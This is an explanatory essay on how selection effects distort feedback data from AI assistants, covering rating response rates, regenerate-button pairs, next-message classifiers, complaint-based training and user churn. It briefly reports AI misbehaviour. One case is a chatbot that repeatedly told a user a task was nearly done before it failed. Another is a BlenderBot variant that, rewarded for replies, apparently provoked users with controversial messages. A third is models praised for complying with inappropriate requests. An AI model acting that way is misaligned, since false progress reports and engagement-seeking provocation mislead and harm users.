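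Random invitations can also produce a biased sample if the company draws from a list that leaves out some users. Moveworks, which sells an AI assistant for workplaces, sends its 1-to-5-star request only to employees who have used the assistant in the previous 8 days, according to its *CSAT in Copilot*, so people who gave up a month ago get no request. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) includes a calculation in which 60% of all users are satisfied, but a survey of active users gives 68%, because dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to be active. In customer-service chatbots built with Intercom, the request appears only if the conversation reaches the step that contains it.

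Assigning users at random to two versions of a product doesn't solve the problem either, because replying is still optional, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. If both versions satisfy 70% of users, but one annoys the rest so much that they close the window before the survey appears, that version will get the better score.

### Measured response rates

The best measurement of who replies to requests for ratings comes from a large recommender system at Google, not an AI assistant. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes surveys that Google showed uniformly to all users, asking how satisfying they found an item they had recently viewed. Users replied to about 2% of the surveys.

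Response rates were higher where satisfaction scores were higher, so the plain average of the replies was probably too favourable. Nobody has scores from the people who didn't reply, so this pattern must come from comparing groups of surveys rather than individual users.

The researchers trained a model to predict how likely each survey was to get a reply, based on features of the user, the item and the situation. They then weighted the replies by inverse propensity, limiting the largest weights to keep the estimates stable. In a live test, recommendations based on the corrected satisfaction model led to fewer dissatisfying experiences, with the largest improvement among users who rarely reply to surveys. But, like weighting by topic, this method can't correct for selection among users with the same modeled features.

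In the BlenderBot 3 data, by contrast, bad answers were about twice as likely as good ones to get a thumbs rating. The products differ in too many ways to conclude that this contrast arises only because requests attract satisfied users and buttons attract dissatisfied ones. In the conversational system described in the previous section's hybrid satisfaction study, most users who heard a feedback question and ignored it had been satisfied.

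The LaunchCast radio study is still the closest comparison of solicited and unsolicited ratings by the same people, although its listeners rated songs rather than AI answers. A chat company could run a cleaner comparison by asking users to rate randomly chosen answers and checking which of those already had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### When, how often and with how many options

The timing of a rating request affects who sees it and what they can judge. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser tool that lets people rate each response as they go or the whole conversation afterwards. Rating each response as it arrives gives finer detail and spares users from rereading the conversation. But a user who has just received some code may not yet know whether it runs, and in the ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, users couldn't change a rating later. Asking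 at the end of the conversation allows time for a better judgement but misses anyone who leaves abruptly. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) gives the example of a dialog that opens after five minutes of work, and notes that passive buttons and links typically generate less feedback.

The company also has to decide whether to sample answers or users. If it asks users to rate one answer in 1,000, heavy users will get more requests, which is right for estimating the quality of all answers. To estimate the share of satisfied users, it should pick users at random instead.

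Asking more often brings in more ratings but may annoy people. Deng and Murari (2021), in *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*, studied spoken questions such as "did that answer your question?" at Amazon. They randomly divided 50,000 customers into a group that might hear these questions, at a rate below 1%, and a group that never heard them. Over three, six and eight weeks they found no reliable difference in how much people used the assistant or how often they complained unprompted. This is good evidence that rare questions do little harm, but the study didn't test frequent ones.

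Deng and Murari studied how often to ask using about 34,000 logged utterances, because they worried that an experiment with many questions would annoy customers. They adjusted statistically for how much each customer used the assistant, what the request was about and other recorded differences. The share of questions that got a valid reply rose at first as customers heard more of them per week, then began to fall at about three a week among the lightest users and above five a week among the heaviest. They suggest that a little repetition helps people get used to replying. Moveworks is far more cautious and sends each employee at most one request every 180 days.

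Yes-or-no questions got more valid replies than requests for a number, such as one to five stars, although the gap shrank with repetition. Numeric ratings carry more information because they separate a mildly disappointing answer from a useless one, but any summary of them needs a cut-off. When Microsoft classifies sessions, for example, it treats four or five stars as a sign of satisfaction and one or two as a sign of dissatisfaction.

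Deng and Murari counted silence, irrelevant remarks and "stop" as non-replies. An angry "stop" may well be a judgement of the answer, or only of being asked to rate it. A company that offers a skip button should record each skip, so that it can at least distinguish people who declined to give a rating from people who never saw the request.

### Making everyone choose

Christakopoulou and colleagues describe the ideal dataset as the one a company would have if it could make every user respond. A product can come close by requiring a click before the user can continue. Fewer people are then missing from the data, but people without an opinion have to click something.

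Suppose 10,000 users must choose between two answers, A and B. Of these users, 2,400 prefer A, 1,600 prefer B and 6,000 see no difference, and 60% of the indifferent users click whichever answer is on the left. If A is always on the left, it gets 2,400 + 3,600 = 6,000 clicks, or 60%. If B is always on the left, A gets 2,400 + 2,400 = 4,800 clicks, or 48%, and appears to lose, although users with a preference favor it three to two.

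Putting each answer on the left half the time removes this bias, but the 60–40 preference for A among people who care is still diluted to 54–46 overall, so the company needs a larger sample to detect it. The company also can't tell from the 54% whether a few people strongly prefer A or many people slightly prefer it.

An "about the same" option, like the one ChatGPT offered after regenerations in 2023, would separate the 6,000 indifferent users from the rest. But it also lets users in a hurry skip the comparison, including those who would have had a preference if they had read both answers. Even a forced choice has a response rate below 100%, because some users will close the window.

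### Learning about the people who don't reply

A company can randomly vary how insistently it asks for a rating. Suppose 5,000 users see a small banner, and 8% reply, 75% of them positively. Another 5,000 see a dialog that stays on screen until they answer or dismiss it, and 30% reply, 60% of them positively. Because assignment was random, the two groups should be about equally satisfied overall, so the lower score in the second group suggests that users who reply only when pressed are less satisfied than those who reply readily.

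The figures also allow an estimate of satisfaction among the reluctant users. The banner produced 300 positive replies out of 400, and the dialog produced 900 out of 1,500. If everyone who would reply to the banner would also reply to the dialog, and give the same rating, the extra 1,100 replies contain 600 positive ones, or 55%. If the 3,500 users who ignored even the dialog are no more satisfied than those 1,100, overall satisfaction is at most 56%, well below the 75% among banner replies. Without that last assumption, it could be as high as 88%.

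An insistent dialog may irritate people into giving lower ratings, which would lower the score even if reluctant users were just as satisfied as the others. The company can reduce this risk by asking both groups the same question and adding a polite reminder for only one.

Following up with a random sample of non-responders gives a more direct answer. In the first example, 9,200 of the 10,000 invited users didn't reply. The company picks 500 of them at random and tries much harder to get a reply, with reminders and perhaps a payment. Suppose 400 reply and 220 of those, or 55%, are satisfied. Applying that figure to all 9,200 silent users gives an overall satisfaction estimate of 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 55% ≈ 57%.

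A hundred people still haven't replied. If they are all dissatisfied, the overall figure is 46%, and if they are all satisfied, it is 65%. Sampling error adds about four points at either end. This range is far narrower than 6% to 98%, and the company has paid for 500 follow-ups instead of 9,200. The follow-up has to be random, because contacting only users who were easy to reach would introduce another selection effect.

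The follow-up also lets the company correct later surveys. At 57% satisfaction, about 10.6% of satisfied users and 4.6% of dissatisfied users replied to the original invitation, a ratio of 2.3. The company can use that ratio to adjust later replies, just as it can use the tilt from a reviewed sample to correct thumbs ratings. It should follow up quickly and show people the conversation again, since few will remember what an assistant told them three weeks earlier.

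## Reading regenerations and follow-up messages as feedback

A company that receives few ratings can instead use implicit feedback, which is user behaviour read as a judgement of the answer. Someone who dislikes an answer may regenerate it, rephrase the question or complain in the next message, and someone who likes it may say thanks or copy the text. Implicit feedback seems to solve the problem of low rating rates, because people produce it while trying to get what they want, and the company doesn't have to interrupt them.

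Selection effects also apply to implicit feedback, such as regenerations and follow-up messages. Users send a follow-up message only if they stay in the conversation, and they usually regenerate a response only if they are dissatisfied or curious. The company then has to guess what the behaviour meant, which is harder than interpreting a thumbs-down.

### Pairs of answers from the regenerate button

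When a user presses the regenerate button, the model normally samples a new answer to the same prompt and conversation history. The company then has two answers to one prompt and some reason to think the user disliked the first.

Suppose that each answer is good with probability 0.7, and that users regenerate after every bad answer and never after a good one. Of 1,000 first answers, 300 are bad, so the log holds 300 pairs. The second answer is good in 210 of them, so it is better in 70% of pairs and worse in none, although the same model wrote both. If the company had regenerated all 1,000 answers itself, the second answer would have been better in 21% of pairs, worse in 21% and about as good in the rest. The second answers look better only because the log contains only pairs whose first answer was bad.

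This can mislead a company that uses regenerations to try out a new model. A model that gives a good answer only half the time would win 50% of these pairs and lose none, even though it is worse than the old model. A fair test would have the old model write the second answer for a random half of the pairs. The old model would then succeed in 70% of its pairs and the new one in 50%. This comparison still covers only prompts on which the old model has just failed.

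The company can learn from a pair which of two answers to this prompt is better. Pairs are useful for training a reward model because both answers went to the same user for the same question, so differences between users or topics can't explain the preference. The 210 pairs with one bad and one good answer are sound examples. But if the company assumes that the second answer is always better, it will also train on 90 pairs in which both answers are bad.

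The pairs don't show how often the model fails. In the example, the second answers' 70% success rate equals the model's overall success rate only because every prompt is equally hard. If half the prompts were easy and always got a good answer, and the other half were hard and got one 40% of the time, the model would still succeed 70% of the time overall. But all 300 regenerations would come from the hard prompts, and only 120 of the second answers, or 40%, would be good.

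Counting regenerations doesn't solve this either. Suppose again that all prompts are equally hard. If only half of the dissatisfied users press the button, the log contains 150 regenerations and the model seems to fail 15% of the time instead of 30%. If every dissatisfied user presses it, and a tenth of the satisfied users also press it out of curiosity, the log contains 370 regenerations. The apparent failure rate is then 37%, and the second answer wins only 57% of the pairs.

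*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a way to turn regenerations into training labels on Chai Research's app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. One of its labelling schemes marked every regenerated response as bad and every other response as good. In the example above, if only half of dissatisfied users regenerate, this scheme labels 150 bad first answers as good, or about 18% of all the first answers it labels good.

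Asking the user to compare the answers, as ChatGPT did in 2023, removes some of the guesswork, but only if the user has seen two answers. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a GPT-4 user describes regenerating after server errors and being asked whether the new response was better or worse, with only an error message to compare it to. In *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, a developer makes the same complaint about network failures and adds that people might think the question is about speed rather than content. Two forum posts don't show how common this was, but a company can easily check its own log for pairs that began with an error.

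Other details of the product change what a pair means:

- According to the design guidelines of Cloudscape, users can regenerate an answer that they stopped partway, so the first answer may be a fragment.
- Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu that offers "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". If the user picks "More Concise", the pair mostly shows what length this user wanted.
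- A reply in the forum thread *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* explains that ChatGPT's "Try again" button now replaces the earlier answer. Users who want to compare the two must then do it from memory.

The company should record which option the user chose and whether the first answer was complete, and leave out pairs that lack a complete first answer.

### Guessing satisfaction from the next message

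Follow-up messages are far more common than regenerations or ratings in a long conversation, and a language model can classify them in bulk. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier that labels an interaction with ChatGPT as Good, Bad or Unknown based on the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

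To check the classifier, OpenAI's researchers had annotators label 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The classifier's kappa with the annotators' most common label was 0.14, and the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.20. For example, if two judges each label 60% of messages Good, 20% Bad and 20% Unknown, they would agree on 44% by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 would mean they agree on about 52%.

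A similar classifier for whether a message concerned paid work reached a kappa of 0.83, so the difficulty seems to come from judging satisfaction. The annotators also had less information because they didn't see the assistant's answer. The researchers kept the satisfaction classifier, arguing that the low scores mainly reflect how hard it is to infer a user's satisfaction from text.

They also compared its labels with their sample of thumbs ratings, 86% of them positive. After a thumbs-up, a Good label was 9.5 times as common as a Bad one. After a thumbs-down, Good and Bad were about equally common. Leaving aside the Unknown labels, 100 rated answers would break down roughly like this:

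| User's rating | Next message labelled Good | Next message labelled Bad |
|---|---|---|
| 86 thumbs-up | 78 | 8 |
| 14 thumbs-down | 7 | 7 |

A Good label from the classifier raises the chance that the user gave a thumbs-up from 86% to about 92%, and a Bad label lowers it only to a little over half. The classifier isn't necessarily at fault for these mismatches, since a user can dislike an answer and politely ask for something else, or like it and then point out a small mistake.

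The ratio of Good to Bad in this table is about 5.7 to 1, compared with between 3 and a little over 4 to 1 in the random sample of all conversations. ChatGPT users who rate may therefore be more satisfied than those who don't, the opposite of what Morandi and Viswanathan assume. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because people who click thumbs-up may also be more likely to write "thanks".

The classifier also works only when the user sends another message, and how often users do so depends on the topic. Suppose that coding answers and casual chats both satisfy 80% of users. Most coders leave once their code works, so 30% of the satisfied ones write again, compared with 90% of the dissatisfied ones. For every 100 coding answers, the log contains 24 follow-up messages from satisfied users and 18 from dissatisfied users, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. In casual chats, 90% of each group writes again,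 so the ratio is 4 to 1.

Chatterji and colleagues found a ratio of 2.7 for technical help and more than 7 for self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality, but some probably reflects which users had a reason to write again. The odds formula for thumbs ratings applies here too, with the chance of writing again in place of the chance of rating. The company again can't calculate it, because some users leave silently.

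### Early attempts to train on behaviour

Researchers tried to train language systems on user behaviour before chat assistants became popular. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, compared user behaviour with star ratings on eBay, which machine-translated product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers could rate a translated title from one to five stars, and half of the rated titles had five.

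Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of these titles. Their average scores had almost no correlation with the shoppers' scores (−0.05), and the annotators barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.12). The shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase. Training the translation system directly on the stars worked no better than training it on stars assigned to translations at random.

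The behavioural data came from searches in which a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English to find matching products, and the shopper clicked on one of the translated titles. The researchers then rewarded translations that used the shopper's own words. Someone who searched for "candado" (lock) should see that word in the title rather than "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. With this reward, 68% of query words appeared in the translated titles, compared with 63% for a system trained on the same logged translations without it.

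The effect on general translation quality was much smaller. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 28.4 to 34.5, but training on the logged translations without the reward had already raised it to 34.4, so most of the gain came from seeing many product titles. The search data were useful because they contained the shopper's own wording, which star ratings lack. They were also heavily selected. The researchers kept only 15% of the logged searches to remove errors from other parts of the search system, and a title that nobody clicked on never entered the log.

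Casual conversation has no search query to compare an answer with, so researchers have used cruder signals. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) worked with 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot had sent to the public. They labelled messages as good using signals such as whether the user replied, or whether the reply was long or joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label, had the bot write 20 candidate messages and picked the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen messages with the bot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for undesirable behaviour.

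| What counted as a good message | Comparisons won minus lost, in points | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bot, no signal | | 17% | 9% |
| User replied | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply had at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| Reply was joyful and had at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Rewarding the bot for any reply made it more controversial without making it better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have provoked users into answering. A user who stays to argue leaves the same kind of record as one who stays because the conversation is interesting, so a company that counts replies as approval will reward the bot for both.

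The Chai researchers also trained on whether conversations continued. In randomized tests on new users, their best system lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The tests are good evidence that the training increased engagement, which was the company's aim. They can't show that the answers improved in other ways, since a user arguing with the chatbot would also lengthen the conversation.

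### Learning from what users complain about

A complaint usually contains more information than a reply, because the user may explain what was wrong. *WildFeedback* (2024) describes how to build training pairs from complaints. In one version, the answer the user complained about becomes the rejected answer, and GPT-4 writes the preferred one, using instructions that include a summary of the user's preferences. The user never sees the new answer, so the pair rests on the assumption that GPT-4 understood the complaint and fixed the problem.

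Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether such complaints help. They used logs from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations, and from LMSYS, whose users compared models on a public site. They first labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, correcting it and asking for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive.

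Their annotators agreed much better than OpenAI's, with a kappa of 0.74 for whether a message was positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. They were labelling what the user did, such as repeating a request, which is easier to see than whether the user was satisfied. But when GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in these conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A training set built this way would therefore leave out any complaints the detector didn't recognize.

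Praise was a poor guide to good answers. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers read some of the conversations and found users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users used praise to encourage the model to do something harmful. Training models to imitate praised answers and avoid criticized ones gave mixed results, and one model scored lower than before on a test of difficult requests.

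Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints was useful. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers in three ways and trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on those answers. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and come from real use. The table gives the results for the WildChat logs, and higher scores are better.

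| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, answered afresh | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that led to complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Prompts that led to complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

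Using the complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores of the three methods but the worst WildBench scores, and Vicuna ended below its starting score on WildBench. With the LMSYS logs, using the complaint again gave the worst WildBench scores for both models, and on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna but not Mistral. Choosing prompts that had led to complaints, without using the complaints themselves, didn't reliably beat choosing prompts at random.

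Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. This seems plausible because many complaints add a wish that wasn't in the original prompt. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was a reasonable answer. Training on the correction could teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone.

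### Whether the tests miss real corrections

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are more useful than these results imply, and that the language models used as judges do not detect the improvement. They first removed complaints that expressed a personal preference, like the vegan one. A language model classified only 48% of the complaints in their sample as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Liu and colleagues do not describe such a filter, which may explain part of the disagreement.

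Two models revised 1,000 answers from real conversations, both with and without seeing the user's complaint. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed it in 53% and 26%. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions, it tended to prefer the one written without the complaint.

That preference could be reasonable if both revisions fixed the problem and one was better written. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not. The judge picked the corrected answer in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could declare a tie, so the remaining cases were not all votes for the wrong answer.

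They repeated the test with errors they had planted in good answers, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, so they knew the right correction. The judge still picked the corrected answer only 55% of the time for the larger model, compared with 81% for the smaller one. Judging was harder on problems the larger model couldn't fix without help. The researchers conclude that a judge tends to miss the same errors as the model it is judging, and that it gives too much credit to changes in style.

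The results on planted errors are good evidence that such judges miss real corrections. The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because another language model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem by checking the revision against the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. On a sample of real cases, this check also agreed only modestly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

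Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but better revisions of one answer don't guarantee better answers to the next user's question. A biased judge doesn't fully explain the results of Liu and colleagues either, since GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and models trained on complaints scored higher on one and lower on the other.

A company could settle the question by training one model on filtered complaints and another on the same prompts without the complaints, then having people with relevant expertise compare the models' answers to new prompts. This would be expensive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small human comparison of the revised answers and found it very difficult, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects that annotators struggled to track the details.

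## Users who leave and tasks they stop bringing

When a user stops using an assistant, the company gets no more ratings, regenerations or complaints from that person. Others keep using it but no longer ask for the kinds of help that went badly. Both make the assistant look better than it is, but they need different remedies.

### How departures raise the average

Suppose 1,000 people sign up in the same month for an assistant whose model never changes, and each brings it one task a month. Half want help with emails. The assistant succeeds at 80% of their tasks, and each of these users has a 90% chance of returning the next month. The other 500 want help with tax returns. The assistant succeeds at 40% of their tasks, and each has a 60% chance of returning.

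| Months after sign-up | Email users left | Tax users left | Success rate in the log | Successful tasks that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 60% | 600 |
| 3 | 365 | 108 | 71% | 335 |
| 6 | 266 | 23 | 77% | 222 |

The success rate rises by 17 points in six months, although nobody gets better answers. The number of successful tasks falls by nearly two thirds, but a company that tracks only the success rate won't notice.

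The distortion is harder to see in most real products because they keep gaining users. If 1,000 such people joined every month, the service would settle at 5,000 email users and 1,250 tax users. The logged success rate would hold steady at 72%, although the assistant succeeds at only 60% of newcomers' tasks. If an advertising campaign then doubled the number of users in a single month, the rate would drop to 66%, and the company might blame its latest model update.

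Inverse propensity weighting can undo the effect if the company can predict who stays, which in this example it can do from the topic of the request. After three months, each remaining email user would count about 1.4 times and each remaining tax user about 4.6 times, which brings the average back to 60%. But after a year, about one of the 500 tax users is left, and that person's tasks would count about 460 times.

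### Whether failures drive people away

The example assumes that people who get worse answers leave sooner. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this assumption with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one, three or five mistakes, on either simple or complicated diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five.

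Mistakes reduced use, but not by much. Someone who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. Actual bids fell by 6 cents across that range instead of 20. Mistakes on simple diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than mistakes on complicated ones. The experiment is good evidence that seeing errors causes people to use a tool less, but it doesn't show how many of a company's users will quit.

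*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated from their ChatGPT histories between December 2022 and January 2024. It used a survival model to estimate how different behaviours were related to the risk that a student stopped using ChatGPT. Revising prompts, showing frustration and asking for clarification all predicted leaving, and companies read these same behaviours as negative feedback. If the pattern holds more widely, the users who supply much of that feedback are also among the most likely to disappear from the logs.

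The strongest predictor of increased use was an apology from ChatGPT. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students find it rewarding when the assistant acknowledges a mistake and repairs it. But an assistant mostly apologises to people who complain, not to students who get a wrong answer and close the window, and people who bother to complain may already intend to keep using the assistant.

Some people tolerate even serious failures. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes a woman whose chatbot repeatedly assured her that a task was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before a meeting with investors. She still valued it because she felt it had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Errors did not much change how people used AI if they felt it had enabled them to do more. However, someone who quit after a similar failure would probably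 be less likely to end up in a study of AI use.

Users who leave may also come back. *State of AI* (2026) covers OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account. Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but some that had started with DeepSeek's models grew again after two or three months as people came back. A company that treated every inactive account as a lost customer would have misclassified these returning users.

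### Why longer-standing Claude users succeed more often

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often.

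They might have brought easier tasks. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

Anthropic discusses three explanations for the gap. People may learn to use Claude better with practice. Early adopters may be more technical, and so may have succeeded more often from the start. Or the gap may come from survivorship, since Anthropic doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude, and those who stayed may have tasks that suit it. The Decoder, a news site, presented the result as evidence of a skill that improves with practice, while Anthropic says only that it is consistent with learning.

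Survivorship alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that half of all new users succeed 75% of the time and the other half 55%, that equal numbers join every month, and that no one improves with experience. If 90% of the more successful users and 80% of the less successful stay each month, users of six months or more will succeed 71% of the time and everyone else 66%.

Comparing users who bring the same task wouldn't remove this gap if those users differ in other ways. Two accountants may both ask for a financial analysis, but one has tidy spreadsheets and the other has scanned invoices. The one with spreadsheets gets better results and is more likely to keep using the assistant. Anthropic writes that its controls rule out simple versions of the problem, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks. That seems right, but the controls wouldn't account for the difference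 between the accountants' files.

To tell the explanations apart, the company needs each person's results from the first month onwards, including those of people who later left. If the model stayed the same, each explanation on its own would predict a different pattern in these results.

| Explanation | The same people, first month and later | First month, those who stayed and those who left | First month, early and recent sign-ups |
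|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Success rises | No difference | No difference |
| Early adopters | No change | No difference | Early sign-ups do better |
| Survivorship | No change | Those who stayed do better | No difference |

In the example with email and tax users, those who remained after three months succeeded 71% of the time, the same rate as in their first month. Those who left had succeeded 50% of the time.

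The model also changes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 three months before the February sample and Opus 4.6 around the time of it, so the same people could succeed more often without having learned anything. A regression can't fully separate the effects of experience, sign-up date and model improvements, because a user's experience is the date of the sample minus the sign-up date. The company has to make an assumption, for example that people who joined in March were as capable as those who joined in June, or keep some users on an old model.

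Luck can also make the users who stay appear to get worse. Suppose every user has a 60% chance of success on every task, and users stay with probability 0.9 if their first task succeeds and 0.6 if it fails. Of those who stay, 69% succeeded in the first month, but only 60% succeed in the second. This drop would hide a real learning effect of less than nine points.

### Sign-up cohorts at ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT's users into cohorts by the quarter they signed up. Within every cohort, messages per weekly active user grew over time, and earlier cohorts sent more than later ones. The researchers attribute the growth to better models and to users discovering new uses.

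The loss of light users could also raise this average, because people who have left no longer count as weekly active users. If 50 people send ten messages a day and 50 send two, the average is six. If all the light users leave, the average rises to ten, while the total falls from 600 messages a day to 500.

In the study, total messages from the earliest cohort declined somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and then passed their previous peak. Nobody can join this cohort late, so some of the people who stayed or came back must have been sending more messages than before. This growth in the total is better evidence of growing use than the average per active user. But, like the longer conversations on Chai's app, it doesn't show that the answers satisfied users.

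### When people stop bringing a task

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users who never leave. Each month, each user brings six writing tasks, of which 90% succeed, and four spreadsheet tasks, of which 30% succeed. The logged success rate is 66%. Eventually all the users conclude that the assistant is bad at spreadsheets and stop bringing it those tasks. The logged success rate rises to 90%, although the model hasn't changed.

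The early log contained 2,800 failed spreadsheet tasks and 600 failed writing tasks a month, but the later log contains only the 600 writing failures. If the company chooses training examples from recent failures, it will keep improving the assistant's writing and neglect its spreadsheet work, where there is much more to gain.

Now the company releases a new model that succeeds at 70% of spreadsheet tasks. The logged success rate stays at 90% as long as nobody tries one. Then some curious users bring 1,000 spreadsheet tasks, and 700 succeed. The overall success rate falls to 87%, so the new model looks worse than the old one, even though it would have raised the rate from 66% to 82% on the tasks that people originally brought.

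*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) describes the same problem in real data. The researchers had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the conversation had succeeded. Among requests that customers' software sent to Claude through its API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the chat website, the success rate fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

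Appel and colleagues' estimate that Claude succeeds at half of 19-hour tasks is an extrapolation from tasks that users chose to bring, so it does not show that Claude could do half of all such tasks. They contrast their data with a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which gives every model the same software tasks. On that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 50% success at 2 hours. Claude's users, by contrast, choose tasks by considering how likely they are to work, how much effort they take to set up and how much time they might save. If users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate in the log overstates what the model can do. A better model may not raise that rate either, since users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks.

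This choice is only one reason for the difference between the chat website and the API. Appel and colleagues point out that people in a chat can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. The data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

There is less evidence on how often people abandon a type of task. Technical help on ChatGPT had one of the lowest ratios of satisfied to dissatisfied follow-ups, but its falling share of messages is not clear evidence that users abandoned it. The share fell from 12% in July 2024 to around 5% a year later, while the total number of messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of technical requests roughly doubled. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that much programming has moved from the chat product to coding tools and the API, and Anthropic also reports that coding is moving from its chat website to the API. The chat log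 doesn't show whether users gave up on a task or now do it with another tool.

Creating and analysing images had an even lower ratio, at 1.7 satisfied follow-ups for each dissatisfied one. Yet the share of messages about images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features. So people don't always stop bringing a task when the results disappoint them, and a prominent release can lead them to try again.

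### Accounts that never enter the sample

Some people use the assistant every day but don't appear in the data. The ChatGPT study covers only consumer plans, not business, enterprise or education plans. Its sample of message content also excludes users who opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18, or weren't logged in, along with deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. Appel and colleagues also restricted their chat sample to the Free, Pro and Max plans. They sampled API traffic separately but analysed each request without linking it to earlier ones, so they couldn't tell whether a customer had tried again or given up.

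The company may have good legal and privacy reasons for these exclusions, but the excluded users probably aren't typical. Business customers presumably bring more paid work, and people with confidential documents have more reason to opt out of training. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 27% of consumer messages in June 2025 were related to work, but that figure shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT as a whole.

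Excluding closed accounts causes a subtler problem, because it also removes the messages people sent before they left. Suppose half the email and tax users who left within six months also closed their accounts. If an analyst then recalculated the success rate for the first month, it would be 64% instead of 60%. The company can avoid this by calculating and saving totals each month, if its privacy rules allow that.

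Weighting can't correct for the excluded accounts, because there are no records from them to weight. The company may be able to count some things without reading messages, such as how many business users return each month, or ask some business customers to share a sample. Otherwise, it can only draw conclusions about the accounts it includes.

### Following everyone who signed up

A company can avoid mistaking departures for improvement by calculating results over everyone who signed up in a given month, including those who have left. For the email and tax users, successful tasks per person who signed up fall from 0.60 in the first month to 0.22 after six months, while the success rate in the log rises.

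The lower number still doesn't measure quality. Some people leave because they have finished a thesis or found a job. Others open a second account, which is why Chatterji and colleagues expect ChatGPT to have more accounts than users. The company may also have replaced the model by the time it has a six-month result.

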